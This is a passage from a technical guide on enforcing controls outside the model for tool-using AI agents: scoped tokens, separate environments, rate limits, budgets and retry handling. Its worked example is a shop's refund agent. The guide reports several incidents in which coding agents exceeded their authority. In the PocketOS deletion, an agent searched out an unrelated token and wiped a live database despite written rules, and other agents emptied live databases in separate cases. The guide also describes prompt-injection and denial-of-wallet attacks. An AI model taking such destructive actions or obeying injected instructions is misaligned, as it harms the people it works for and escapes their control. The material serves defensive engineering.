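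Because the request was fixed, the test shows how the framework handles a bad call but not how often a model makes one. For that frequency, he cites his separate benchmark of 27 models, in which attackers disguised their instructions as a necessary part of the task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorized action in 60% of trials and the 15 flagship models in 19%. Individual models ranged from 0% to 100%, and newer ones may do better. A shop that picks a cheaper model for its high-volume support desk should still expect more bad requests to reach its checks.

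A fixed list of permitted values works well for the shop's payout account, which rarely changes. The permitted order differs on every ticket, so code has to look it up from the customer's login and the order database. If the harness took the customer number from the ticket's text or asked the model for it, an attacker could alter the check along with the request. Mellafe Zuvic rules this out by requiring that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even indirectly.

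For the kettle, the refund service should confirm that order 7731 belongs to customer 5182, that she paid for it, that this refund plus any earlier ones doesn't exceed the price, and that the money will go back to the original card. These checks won't catch a customer who lies about the kettle being broken. Builders often write rules like these only as instructions to the model. Shah and Kathrotia cite research on agents' instruction files in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness.

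### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. News reports disagree about the key involved. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* calls it a "root API token", while Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* says the company let the agent operate with production-level access.

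In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, says the company created the token to add and remove web domains at Railway, its hosting provider. The agent was working in staging, a rehearsal copy of the system, and found the token in a file unrelated to its task. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes a long-lived token on the user's machine with access to the whole account. It was an ordinary token with far more authority than its minor job needed. "Root" fairly describes its power, but PocketOS hadn't given it to the agent for this task.

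Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a weaker token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens couldn't be narrowed by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, down to a single environment of one project, though he admits that Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. Both can be partly right, because the project tokens he describes restrict where the holder can act but not which operations it can perform there. A token for managing the live site's domains could probably still have deleted the site's data.

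| What happened | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|
| The agent hit a credential error in staging and set out to delete a storage volume to fix it | An approval step enforced outside the model |
| It searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file | A sandbox containing only the files for the task, or a broker holding the token |
| It used the token to request the deletion | A token that permits only domain changes |
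| Railway deleted the live volume at once | A delay before permanent deletion |
| The backups stored in the volume disappeared too | Backups in separate storage that the token can't delete |

The first three controls would have prevented the deletion, and the last two would have made it easy to reverse. A short-lived token would probably also have helped, since it would have expired soon after the domain work. But expiry offers no protection once an agent holds a working token, because the deletion took only nine seconds by Crane's account.

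PocketOS had written rules against destructive commands, and the model listed them when Crane later asked for an explanation. The answer is poor evidence of why the model acted, since a model can produce a plausible account after the fact. But the answer does suggest that the rules were in the prompt and did not stop the model.

Crane wrote his account about 30 hours after the deletion, when PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup and he was helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records and emails. Railway has since recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab. Railway keeps its own disaster backups at another site, but the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. It already waited 48 hours before erasing volumes deleted through its website, and it now does the same when a program requests the deletion.

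### Separate environments and backups

A delay of that kind protects against deleting a whole volume, but not against commands that empty a database and leave the volume in place. On 28 July 2026 an agent emptied a personal web project's database in this way, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database and let it run commands and fix problems on its own.

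The agent used a database tool called Prisma to compare two versions of the database's structure. Prisma needed a "shadow" database, a disposable copy in which it could replay earlier changes, but the agent gave it the live database's address instead. Prisma's own explanation, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), confirms that the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. All 22 tables lost their contents, including users and reviews. Two of the tables vanished because the old change files didn't mention them. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

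The command was `prisma migrate diff`, which sounds like a harmless comparison. A filter that blocked words such as "drop" and "reset" would have let it through, and a tired reviewer might have too. The danger came from one argument, the database address. Prisma's newest version removes this particular risk by eliminating the shadow database. But as Madden acknowledges, no tool can stop a program that holds the live credentials from connecting directly and running any command.

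The dependable remedy is to separate the environments by giving the test system its own database and credentials that the live system rejects. An agent that confuses the two addresses then gets an error message. Labelling one database "test" or starting a new project on shared infrastructure isn't enough. Alexey Grigorev started a new project on infrastructure shared with his education site, DataTalks.Club. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that his agent deleted the existing site's database in March while cleaning up duplicates it had created by mistake.

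The shop can test whether its test environment is separate from the live database by trying to open that database from the test environment, which should fail. Its support agent has to work with live data but never needs to change the database's structure, so the agent's database account should lack permission to delete tables. A separate release process should make structural changes after testing them on a copy.

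Backups belong in a separate account, under credentials that no agent can reach, and someone should practise restoring them. Restoring a backup can also lead an agent to repeat payments. If the shop restored the previous night's backup, it could lose a day's record of 400 tickets and 40 refunds. The payment service would already have paid those refunds, but the restored orders would show them as unpaid. PocketOS had a similar problem when its restored database was missing newer customers whom Stripe was still billing. The shop should keep its agent switched off until staff have compared the restored orders with the payment service's records.

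## Rate limits on tool calls

A token that is valid for only one order keeps the agent from refunding another customer's order, but the agent can still issue many refunds that pass every check. A mistake in the refund rules might make every ticket eligible, or a fraudster might complain about fifty real orders. A rate limit caps how many actions the agent can take in a given period. It doesn't separate valid refunds from invalid ones, but it keeps the loss small until someone notices the problem.

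### What a limit protects

The shop's model provider limits requests so that it can divide its computing capacity among customers. The courier limits how often the shop can look up deliveries, to keep the tracking service running. Neither limit is meant to control refunds, so the shop has to set its own refund limit. Twenty refunds in an hour would put little load on any of the computers involved but could cost the shop $2,000.

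Engineers can find the right limit for a tracking service by increasing the load until the service breaks, as Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* recommends. For refunds, the owner has to decide how much money the shop can afford to lose before a person steps in.

### Windows and buckets

The simplest limiter uses a fixed window. It counts calls with a single counter that resets at the start of every hour. With a limit of 20 an hour, an agent could issue 20 refunds at 10:59 and another 20 at 11:00, or 40 in about a minute.

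A limiter can avoid this by storing the time of every call and counting those in the last 60 minutes. Desgats explains in *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains* that storing every time took too much memory and processing for Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites. Cloudflare instead chose a sliding-window counter, which estimates the recent rate from two numbers. Suppose the limit is 50 requests a minute, and a visitor made 42 in the previous minute and 18 in the first 15 seconds of this one. Three quarters of the previous minute still lies within the last 60 seconds, so the estimate is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5, just under the limit. In a test on 400 million requests, the method wrongly allowed or blocked 0.003%.

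The estimate assumes that calls arrived evenly through the previous window, but a runaway agent may make them in a burst. Under a limit of 20 an hour, 20 refunds issued at 10:59 count as only ten by 11:30, so the agent could issue ten more and reach 30 in 31 minutes. *Rate Limiting Strategies*, the guide to a software library called limits, recommends the exact method where accuracy matters more than memory. At 40 refunds a day, the shop can easily store every timestamp.

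A token bucket allows short bursts while holding down the long-run rate. The bucket holds up to B tokens and refills at r tokens an hour. Each call removes one token, and a call that finds the bucket empty has to wait or fail. (These tokens are only a count, unrelated to access tokens or to the pieces of text that a model reads.) In any period of length t, the number of calls can't exceed

B + rt

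because the bucket holds at most B tokens at the start and at most rt more arrive before the end. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a textbook chapter, gives a fuller proof. The bound holds whenever the period starts, so an agent gains nothing by waiting for the hour to turn.

### How much the shop can lose

Suppose the shop sets B = 10 and r = 10 an hour for refunds of $100 or less, which don't need approval. It normally issues 38 such refunds in an eight-hour day, just under five an hour, so customers should rarely have to wait. If the agent misbehaves, at most 10 + 10 = 20 refunds get through in the first hour. The table compares this with an agent that issues one $100 refund a second without a limit, assuming the account holds enough money.

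| Time until someone stops the agent | Most it can pay out with the limit | Payout without a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10 refunds, $1,000 | 60 refunds, $6,000 |
| 1 hour | 20 refunds, $2,000 | 3,600 refunds, $360,000 |
| 8 hours | 90 refunds, $9,000 | 28,800 refunds, $2,880,000 |

In the earlier example of a lost confirmation, where the agent paid out $1,200 in repeated $30 refunds, the bucket would limit the total to $330 over the same period. An idempotency key would cut that to a single $30 refund.

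Ten refunds can still go out in the first few seconds. The textbook describes combining two buckets, one for the peak rate and another for the average. The shop could add a second bucket that holds two refunds and gains one every two minutes. No more than four refunds could then go out in the first five minutes, leaving time for an alert to reach somebody, and the hourly maximum would stay at 20. However, if three customers deserve refunds at the same moment, the third would wait two minutes.

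The $2,000 figure depends on the $100 ceiling as much as on the bucket. If m is the most damage one call can do, the most damage in time t is m(B + rt). For the PocketOS deletion, m was the whole live database. The agent needed only one call, and any bucket with a token in it would have let that call through. Only other controls, such as narrower permissions, can protect against such a call.

The same problem can be harder to notice if the developer adds a tool that refunds a list of orders in one call. The limiter should then remove one token for each order on the list.

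An agent that issued bad refunds day and night, staying just within the rate limit, could pay out $169,000 in a week, so the shop also needs a cap on total refunds.

### Which calls share a counter

A rarely used but costly tool needs its own counter, because a limit on total calls can miss a surge in its use. The shop makes about 300 tool calls an hour, so its developer might set a single limit of 600 an hour for all tools. Refunds make up only 40 of the day's 2,400 calls. If a bug increased them tenfold, to 400 a day, the total would rise by just 15%, well within the limit. If the agent did nothing but issue refunds, the limit would still allow 600 an hour, worth up to $60,000.

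A rate limit's key is the set of values that determine which counter a call goes to. Microsoft's *Design throttling to improve resilience* recommends keying limits by at least the calling program's identity and the operation's name, and requiring each call to pass every limit that applies to it. It advises against a single limit for a whole service, because an outdated limit can cut off everyone at once. Microsoft's guidance is meant to prevent overload, but the same keys work for limiting losses.

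The rate-limit key should include the agent's identity so that the shop can slow or stop its support agent while staff continue to issue refunds by hand. That identity must stay the same across runs. If every ticket started a run with a new identity and a full bucket, 400 tickets would provide enough tokens for 4,000 refunds.

Suppose instead that a software company runs the same support agent for 50 shops. Each shop is a tenant, a customer that shares the system with others. If all the shops shared one refund counter, a bug at one could use up the allowance of the other 49. Google's *Handling Overload* describes per-customer limits that confine errors to whichever customer exceeds its share. In its example, the shares add up to more than the available computing power, because customers' use rarely peaks at the same time. This works for computing capacity but is unsafe for refund limits,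 because one faulty update could affect all 50 shops in the same hour. The company would therefore also need a cap on total refunds across all the shops.

Parallel workers, the copies of a program that split its work, must also share a counter. If the shop ran its agent on five servers, each with its own bucket, the textbook's bound would become 5B + 5rt, or 100 refunds and $10,000 in the first hour. Microsoft warns that per-machine limits loosen as a system grows, because each added machine gets its own allowance.

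The workers can keep one token count in a shared database. Each worker has to check the count and subtract its token in a single step that no other worker can interrupt. Otherwise, two workers might both read that one token remains and both issue a refund. If the database goes down, the shop should hold refunds but can let order lookups continue.

### How model providers count

A model provider's limit is a poor substitute for the shop's own. The shop makes about 2,800 model requests a day, or six a minute. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists 4,000 requests a minute as the lowest standard limit for Claude Opus 5.5, so the agent could run hundreds of times faster than normal before reaching that limit.

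Providers' limits matter more for keeping the agent running, and providers count usage in different ways. OpenAI and Google describe their limits in their developer documentation, and AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock* covers Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from several companies. The providers differ most in how they treat max_tokens, a setting that caps the length of the model's reply.

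| Provider | What it counts | Effect of a high max_tokens | Who shares the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute | None | The organisation, with optional lower limits for each workspace |
| OpenAI | Requests and tokens, per minute and per day | Can use up the limit, even if the reply is short | The organisation and the project |
| Google (Gemini) | Requests per minute and per day; input tokens per minute | None, because the token limit covers input | The project |
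| AWS (Bedrock) | Tokens per minute and per day, with output weighted up to 15 times for some models | Reserves the full amount at the start, then returns what the reply didn't use | The account, with a separate per-minute limit for each model |

In one of AWS's examples, a request with max_tokens set to 32,000 reserves 36,000 tokens at the start but ends up counting as 9,000. An agent with a high max_tokens could therefore run out of quota while using little of it. A company that moves from Anthropic's own service to Bedrock may have to lower max_tokens, which previously had no effect on its limits.

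An agent resends its growing conversation with every model request, so it also matters whether repeated text counts toward the limit. Anthropic and AWS don't count input read from a cache, a stored copy of text they have already processed. In Anthropic's example, a limit of two million input tokens a minute allows ten million in total if 80% come from the cache.

Creating another API key doesn't raise any of these limits, because all the keys in a project or organisation share the same allowance. A developer who runs a large test could use up the allowance the live agent needs. On Anthropic's service, the shop can prevent this by putting tests in a separate workspace with a lower limit.

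Anthropic and OpenAI also reject traffic that grows too quickly, even if it is below the stated limit. A company that restarts its agents after an outage should release the backlog gradually.

### How retries multiply

Software often retries failed calls because many failures are brief. Suppose a refund request passes through the shop's refund service, the broker and the payment company's client library, and each makes up to three attempts. If the payment service is failing, each attempt by the refund service leads to three by the broker, and each of those leads to three by the library, so the payment service receives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests. The model then receives an error message and may request the refund again. If it requests the refund three times in all, the payment service receives 81 requests.

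*Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, gives an example in which five layers each make three attempts, which multiplies the load on a struggling database by 243. An engineer writing on DZone, a site for programmers, describes stacked retries that turned one click into between nine and 27 calls to a slow stock system and caused a partial outage. An agent's retries can also use up the user's allowance without finishing any work, because retries that hit the rate limit still count against it, according to the engineer's blog tianpan.co (2026). OpenAI counts failed requests toward its limits.

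Retries can also push refunds past the limit. If the shop counts refunds in the harness, above the layers that retry, 20 counted refunds could become 540 payment requests. Those requests would refund $54,000 if the payment service treated each as new. The shop should count requests at the last point before the payment service and deduct a token for every attempt, including retries.

Amazon usually retries at only one layer, and tianpan.co recommends at most two or three retries across the whole stack. In the shop, the broker could handle the retries. The harness should then tell the model that the refund is pending and that it shouldn't request another, since an error message alone may prompt it to try again. Google's servers can send a similar reply to other programs, "overloaded; don't retry".

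A program can also limit its retries as a share of its traffic. Google's clients try a request up to three times, which could nearly triple the load on a failing service. They also stop retrying once retries reach 10% of their requests, which limits the increase to about 10%. AWS's *Retry behavior* describes a version of this limit built into Amazon's programming tools, in which retries draw on a token bucket that successful requests refill.

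The program should spread out the remaining retries. With exponential backoff, it waits one second before its first retry, then two, then four, up to a maximum. But if 12 of the shop's runs fail together when the order database restarts, identical waits would make them all retry at the same time. Adding a random delay, known as jitter, separates them. A server can also send a wait time in a field called Retry-After. OpenAI advises treating that time as a minimum and adding a small random delay to it.

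Some errors aren't worth retrying. Providers signal a rate limit with the status code 429, "Too Many Requests". Anthropic also returns 429 when a customer reaches its monthly spending cap, but without a Retry-After header, and every retry fails until the next month begins or the customer gets a higher cap. A harness that treats every 429 as temporary could keep retrying for weeks.

Advice also conflicts on code 503, which means a service is unavailable. Microsoft recommends retrying only if the reply includes retry instructions, while OpenAI recommends retrying an overloaded model with increasing delays even without them. The harness therefore needs separate retry rules for each service it calls.

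### Queues and genuine surges

When a call exceeds the limit, the shop can delay or reject it. Old requests often aren't worth answering. Google gives the example of a web search that has waited ten seconds, by which time the user has probably refreshed the page. The shop should queue a refund, though, because it still owes the money. When the refund's turn comes, the harness should obtain a new access token, and the refund service should check the order again in case staff have already paid.

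Suppose a batch of kettles is faulty and 60 customers ask for their $30 back at the same time. The bucket lets ten refunds through immediately, and the other 50 take five hours. The limiter can't distinguish this from fraud by the number of refunds alone. A member of staff who has confirmed the fault could raise the refill rate to 60 an hour for two hours, but this would raise the worst case for those two hours to 130 refunds, or $13,000. The agent should not be able to change the limit.

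The shop could avoid most of the delay by counting dollars instead of refunds. A bucket that holds $1,000 and refills at $1,000 an hour has the same worst case of $2,000 in the first hour. The 60 kettle refunds total $1,800 and would clear in about 48 minutes. *Handling Overload* makes a similar case about computing capacity, where Google found that counting requests misjudged the load because some requests used far more resources than others.

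If the surge overloads the shop's own order database, delaying refunds won't be enough, and the shop will have to reject some work so that the rest succeeds. This is called load shedding. Google marks each request with one of four levels of importance and rejects the least important first. The shop might pause its stock report so that it can keep answering customers.

### Attackers who use up a shared limit

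Dehghantanha lists exhausting a victim's quotas among attackers' goals. At the shop, anyone who emptied the refund bucket would delay refunds for honest customers. The refund service should check who owns an order before it takes a token. Otherwise, one person could empty the bucket by requesting refunds on strangers' orders, even if the service refused every request.

The shop could also allow each customer one unattended refund a day. An attacker would then need ten customer accounts with refundable orders to empty a full bucket. Such a limit should be keyed to something that is expensive to get many of. Let's Encrypt (2025), which issues free security certificates to websites, didn't require an email address, so it limited the number of certificates for each registered domain, and registering a domain costs money. Customer accounts at the shop are free, so a limit per payment card would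 be harder to evade than a limit per account.

An attacker with enough cards could still empty the bucket, because the shop-wide cap has to cover all customers together. The shop can send any further refund requests to staff, whose refunds don't draw on the agent's bucket. Honest customers would then wait longer, but the agent still couldn't pay out more than $2,000 in the first hour.

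## Spending budgets and stop conditions

An agent that stayed just within the shop's refund limit day and night could still pay out $169,000 in a week. To prevent that, the shop needs a budget, which caps the total money, tokens or calls that a task or account may use. A budget of $2,000 a day for unattended refunds, about twice the normal total, would limit the same agent to $14,000 a week.

The model bill can also grow unnoticed. Suppose the agent gets stuck on one ticket and makes one model request a minute for eight hours. The shop normally makes six requests a minute, so no rate limit would stop the agent. But the harness resends the whole conversation with every request, so it would send 232 million tokens over those eight hours. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens, so the input alone would cost $927.

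### The cost of resending the conversation

Suppose the first prompt contains p tokens and each turn adds d more, made up of the model's tool call and the result. The first request sends p tokens, the second p + d, and the third p + 2d. Over n turns, the total input is

np + dn(n − 1)/2

because the added text comes to d(0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1)). With p = 4,000 and d = 2,000, ten turns use 130,000 tokens and fifty turns use 2.65 million. A run with five times as many turns therefore uses about 20 times as many tokens.

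Prompt caching lowers the price of these tokens without changing their number. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens to store text for five minutes and $0.20 per million to read it back. The table assumes the cache never expires between turns.

| Turns | Input tokens | Input cost without caching | Input cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (a normal ticket) | 70,000 | $0.28 | $0.09 |
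| 10 | 130,000 | $0.52 | $0.13 |
| 50 | 2,650,000 | $10.60 | $1.02 |
| 480 (the stuck ticket) | 231,840,000 | $927 | $51 |

Reading from the cache costs a fortieth of the normal input price on Claude Fable 5.2 but a tenth on GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Pricing*. Fifty turns on GPT-6 Astra would cost $3.82 with caching and $26.50 without.

A small mistake can lose the discount. *Silent and Costly* (2026) explains that the start of the new prompt has to match the stored text exactly. If the shop's developer put the current time at the top of the prompt, nothing after it would match. Fifty turns on Opus 5.5 would then cost $13.25, more than with caching switched off, because the shop would pay to store the whole prompt on every turn. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) measured savings of 41% to 80% from caching across four models, all since superseded. The agents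 in that study began with 10,000 tokens of fixed instructions, which suits caching.

Delays also lose the cache discount. If a ticket with a 100,000-token prompt waits three hours for a manager, the input for the next request costs 50 cents instead of two cents. OpenAI also warns that continuing a session doesn't guarantee a cache hit. Prices can also rise partway through a run. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens, which happens on the fiftieth turn in this example. A budget should therefore assume the highest price that could apply to a call until the provider reports the actual usage.

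### Alerts, counters and reservations

Suppose the shop allows $1 of model use per ticket. It could enforce this limit in three ways, which would have different results on the stuck ticket. An alert emails someone once spending reaches $1. A counter adds up the cost of finished calls and blocks the next call once the total reaches $1. A reservation sets aside the most a call could cost before the call goes out, and blocks the call if too little of the budget is left.

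The figures below assume that caching works, that each reply uses 300 tokens, and that the harness allows replies of up to 8,000.

| Mechanism | When the stuck run stops | Spent by then |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | When someone reads the email and acts, or after 480 turns if nobody does | Up to $54 |
| Counter | After 41 turns | $1.01 |
| Reservation | After 26 turns | $0.57 |

The counter overshoots by only a cent here, but it doesn't limit the cost of the last call. If that call missed the cache and produced a full-length reply, the total would be about $1.56. The reservation can't overshoot as long as its estimate is high enough, but it stops the run with 43 cents unspent because the next call could cost 44 cents, even though it would probably have cost about three cents.

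Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, describe the full procedure for a reservation:

1. Before the call, the gateway (the program that all calls pass through) counts the input tokens, adds the longest permitted reply, and moves that amount out of the available budget.
2. It records that it is about to send the call, then sends it.
3. When the provider reports the actual usage, the gateway charges that amount and returns the rest. It charges for failed calls too, if they used tokens.
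4. It checks the result before passing it to the agent.

If no reply arrives, the reservation stays in place until the gateway confirms the outcome. Returning the money early would let the agent spend it twice.

The same procedure works even better for refunds, because the shop knows the exact cost beforehand. It can set aside $30 of the day's refund budget for the kettle, release the money if the payment service confirms that the refund failed, and keep it reserved if the confirmation gets lost.

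*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) describes a test in which an agent caught in a retry loop had two cents to spend. Khan tried three frameworks that limit the number of steps and two tools that add up costs after each call. All five overspent in all 30 runs, while his own program, which reserves money before each call, never did. The runs were nearly identical, so they are closer to a single demonstration than to 30 separate trials. His program also never overspent in a separate set of 160 runs that were more varied. With a single agent, a four-line Python counter using the same cost estimates did just as well, so the shop wouldn't need special software.

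Reservations rely on cost estimates, which can be far off. Khan's default method sets aside four to six times the actual cost. Counting the tokens exactly removes nearly all of the excess but delays each call by one to two seconds. He also warns that with some reasoning models, hidden text beyond the reply limit is billed, so even a careful reservation can be too small.

When little money is left, *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, shortens the next reply to fit the remaining tokens. Chen and Lyu's team forbids this and refuses the call instead. Refusing seems safer for the shop, since a reply cut off halfway could leave it with an incomplete tool call or half an email. *Concordat* also shows how easily budget code can fail. Version 0.0.3 ignored an exhausted dollar budget and let an agent increase its own allowance by giving a helper a negative amount. The next version fixed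 both bugs.

### Parallel agents sharing a budget

Parallel agents can overspend a shared budget, just as parallel workers can overdraw a shared token bucket. Khan tested this with three sub-agents (helpers that a main agent starts) sharing a budget of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. Each made one call costing 23 units. In all 30 runs, the three sub-agents checked the counter while it still showed the full 60, so they all went ahead and spent 69 units in total. A developer who tests one agent at a time would never see this overspending.

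Khan then added a lock, which lets only one sub-agent at a time check the budget and reserve from it. With the lock, the sub-agents never overspent in 30 runs. However, each call reserved 31 of the 60 units, so the first left too little for another, and two of the three sub-agents did no work. If they had waited for the first call to settle at 23 units, the remaining 37 would have covered a second call. A locked counter in another programming language also never overspent, but that test proves little, because its three calls used only one unit each and couldn't have exceeded the budget.

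Dividing the budget among sub-agents beforehand avoids the need for a shared counter. *Concordat* deducts a sub-agent's allowance from its parent's budget, so the two can't spend the same money. But each share has to be large enough to cover the sub-agent's reservation. When Khan split 60 units three ways, none of the sub-agents ran, because each got 20 units and needed to reserve 31. With 100 units, all three finished and spent a total of 69.

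### Khan's catalogue of overruns

Khan also collected public reports of agents that spent more than their users intended. He searched the GitHub issue trackers of 21 software projects for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept 110 cases from 2023 to April 2026. He counts 63 as confirmed overruns. The other 47 are mostly requests for a budget feature or maintainers' admissions that their project lacked one. The largest reported loss was about $2,150, and one Claude Code user spent $235 in four days.

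A second person independently labelled the cases as fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainers' comments or feature requests. The two sets of labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.837, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That score is high, but it doesn't cover the separate grouping that produced the figure of 63. Khan says the line between an overrun and a feature request depends partly on convention.

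Khan attributes 27 of the 110 cases to retry loops, 22 to missing or faulty cost reporting, 13 to growing context, 12 to the lack of any budget feature and 11 to delegation among agents. The two raters' agreement about causes was only 0.44, and retry loops weren't among the causes they identified consistently, so the ranking is rough.

The catalogue shows that overruns recur in many independent projects. It can't show how often they happen, because Khan chose projects partly for having such complaints and nobody counted the runs that went well. He also checked 20 popular projects chosen without cost-related keywords and found qualifying cases in 12. One person classified the cases, and the result still doesn't give a rate per run, so a team can't use these figures to estimate its chance of an overrun next month.

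### Attacks that run up the bill

In a denial-of-wallet attack, an attacker makes a victim pay for useless computing. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) studies attackers who control the results of an outside tool that an agent already uses. They can pad the results and encourage further calls, which raises both d and n in the cost formula. They need no password, and the agent may still finish its task.

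Zhang and colleagues ran 243 sessions on six families of models. In the wider set of sessions for which they had prices, the most expensive of 69 attacks cost $3.40, while the most expensive of nine normal sessions cost 2.5 cents. In the worst case, the total input was 14,293 times the size of the first prompt, partly because a first prompt can be very short. These costs are small for one session, but an attacker could start many sessions with a public support desk.

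They then compared ways of handling old tool results. Keeping them all cost an average of 21% to 36% more than deleting or summarising them. On 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, agents with summaries succeeded on 10 with one provider and 11 with the other, while agents whose old results had been deleted succeeded on only 2 with each. Ordinary code wrote the summaries, so they needed no extra model calls.

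The team also tested four limits in the harness, on prompt size, growth between prompts, number of tool calls and total cost, which together stopped all 41 recorded attacks. Replaying a recording is an easy test because the attacker can't react, but the limits also stopped six sequences designed to evade the growth check. In live tests, the limits stopped 23 of 25 attack sessions, and a provider's own size limit stopped the other two. Of the 95 public tool-server projects that the team read in full, only 17 had any of these limits and only one limited cost, though some may set limits elsewhere.

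Chen and colleagues tested their *Bounded Autonomy* system on simulated customer service tasks, which resemble the shop's tickets. They gave two agents the same plan for each task and added budgets, monitoring and a recovery procedure to one of them. Without attacks, both agents succeeded on 76% of tasks when built on Qwen3.8-Flash, and they used almost the same number of tokens. The table shows the results at the highest attack levels.

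| Attack | Tokens saved by the controls | Success without controls | Success with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding that stays in the conversation | 22.5% | 57% | 43% |
| One very large tool result | 76.9% | Three points higher than with controls | Three points lower than without |
| Repeated false errors | 5.1% | 43% | 48% |

A simple limit on the size of tool results, which the other agent lacked, may explain much of the large saving in the second row. The first row is more troubling because the controls saved less than a quarter of the tokens while the success rate fell by 14 points. An attacker who can't run up the bill may still be able to use up the budget and stop the task.

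### Step limits, deadlines and circuit breakers

A step limit caps the number of turns in a run. It is easy to set and ends most loops, but it controls cost poorly because some turns cost much more than others. In the earlier example, the fiftieth prompt is more than 25 times as long as the first. In Khan's tests on several providers, agents with step limits spent up to about 14 times their dollar budget.

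A deadline can end a run that is stuck waiting for a tool. If the tool never responds, the agent makes no more calls and spends nothing, so neither a budget nor a step limit will end the run. The shop could give each tool call 30 seconds and each ticket ten minutes of working time, which shouldn't include time spent waiting for a manager's approval.

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops calls once a failure or cost threshold is crossed. The shop's breaker might suspend refunds across all tickets after five payment calls in a row fail, then allow one refund a few minutes later to test whether the service has recovered. Chen and Lyu's gateway also checks for identical calls, repeated errors and loops that make no progress. These signs can reveal a problem before the agent has spent most of its budget.

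Cost-based breakers act late. The one that Zhang and colleagues tested blocks further calls once spending passes $0.10, but it can't undo the call that exceeded the limit. In their tests with all four limits active, the most expensive run stopped at $0.105. If the call were a $30,000 bank transfer instead of a model call, this kind of breaker would be useless, and only a check before the call would help.

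The provider's monthly spending cap, set outside the harness, is a useful last resort. It limits the company's bill, but reaching it stops every agent on the account at once.

### Stopping halfway through a task

Suppose the agent exhausts the kettle ticket's budget after the fifth tool call, which pays the refund, but before the sixth, which sends the reply. The customer has her $30 but has heard nothing, so she may open another ticket. If the payment confirmation was also lost, a new run might refund her again.

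The shop can avoid most of this by checking the budget before the refund instead of after it. The harness should start an irreversible step only if enough money remains to finish the ticket. The shop could also have ordinary code send a standard message about the refund, so that telling the customer never depends on the model budget.

When a run has to stop, Chen and Lyu's team freeze it so that no new calls start, and find out what happened to the calls already sent. The next run may retry a refund that the payment service confirms it never made, but must not repeat one that went through. If the outcome is unknown, the system has to check the payment service's records, and it must not retry if they don't show what happened. *Agent libOS* follows a similar rule after a crash and never treats a missing reply as proof that nothing happened.

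An interrupted run also needs money to resume, but giving it a fresh budget would defeat the cap, because an attacker could interrupt the run repeatedly and collect a new allowance each time. Chen and Lyu's team instead set aside part of the total for recovery at the start, limit the number of attempts, and never refill the pool. Under the three attacks, averaged over all levels, 55% to 64% of tasks succeeded with recovery and 21% to 31% without it.

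### How tight a budget should be

Every budget stops some legitimate work. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) measured this loss by giving two small open models short programs to repair. In the main experiment, a cap large enough for about two ordinary attempts lowered the success rate from 73.5% to 53.5% and the tokens used per repaired program from 13,720 to 1,179. Most of the saving came from stopping hopeless runs, since a quarter of the uncapped runs continued to a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens. A somewhat looser cap would probably have stopped those runs too and kept more of the successes.

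Telling the agent about its budget didn't help. Nabi and colleagues compared a sentence stating the budget with an unrelated sentence of the same length. Agents given the budget did 2.8 points worse, which could be chance. The unrelated sentence raised success by 7.2 points over no sentence, so without it as a control, they might have credited the budget message with an improvement. Stronger models on longer tasks may respond differently, but the shop shouldn't expect stating the budget in the prompt to save money.

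Fixed limits do the most harm to long tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that a limit of five tool-using turns in a row interrupted all 60 of their legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps. A fixed budget of 10 cents stopped 9 of 24 tasks, each with 9 of its 10 milestones complete. When the harness could release up to 16 cents after confirming progress, 22 tasks succeeded instead of 13. The average cost per session rose from 9.9 to 11.3 cents, but the cost per completed task fell from about 18 cents to about 12. The experiment can't show that checking progress helped, because the agents also had more money to spend.

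A normal ticket at the shop costs about 13 cents in model use. If a $1 budget wrongly stops four tickets a day, and each costs $5 of staff time to finish by hand, the budget costs $20 a day. A stuck ticket costs at most $54 with caching, so the budget would have to catch one every two or three days to be worthwhile. A $5 budget would stop far fewer good tickets and still save up to $49 on a stuck one. The shop should also cap model spending for the whole day at perhaps $150, about three times the normal total. Without this cap, a faulty update that made all 400 tickets loop could cost more than $21,000 in a day while using only a tenth of the provider's request limit.

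The refund budget should be tighter, because a wrong refund costs far more than a wasted model call and is harder to recover. But refunds for the 60 faulty kettles would add $1,800 to a normal day's total of about $1,000, exceeding the $2,000 cap. Staff would have to raise the cap for the day or issue the remaining refunds themselves, which is a little extra work in return for limiting what a faulty agent can pay out overnight.

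## What a valid approval must record and enforce

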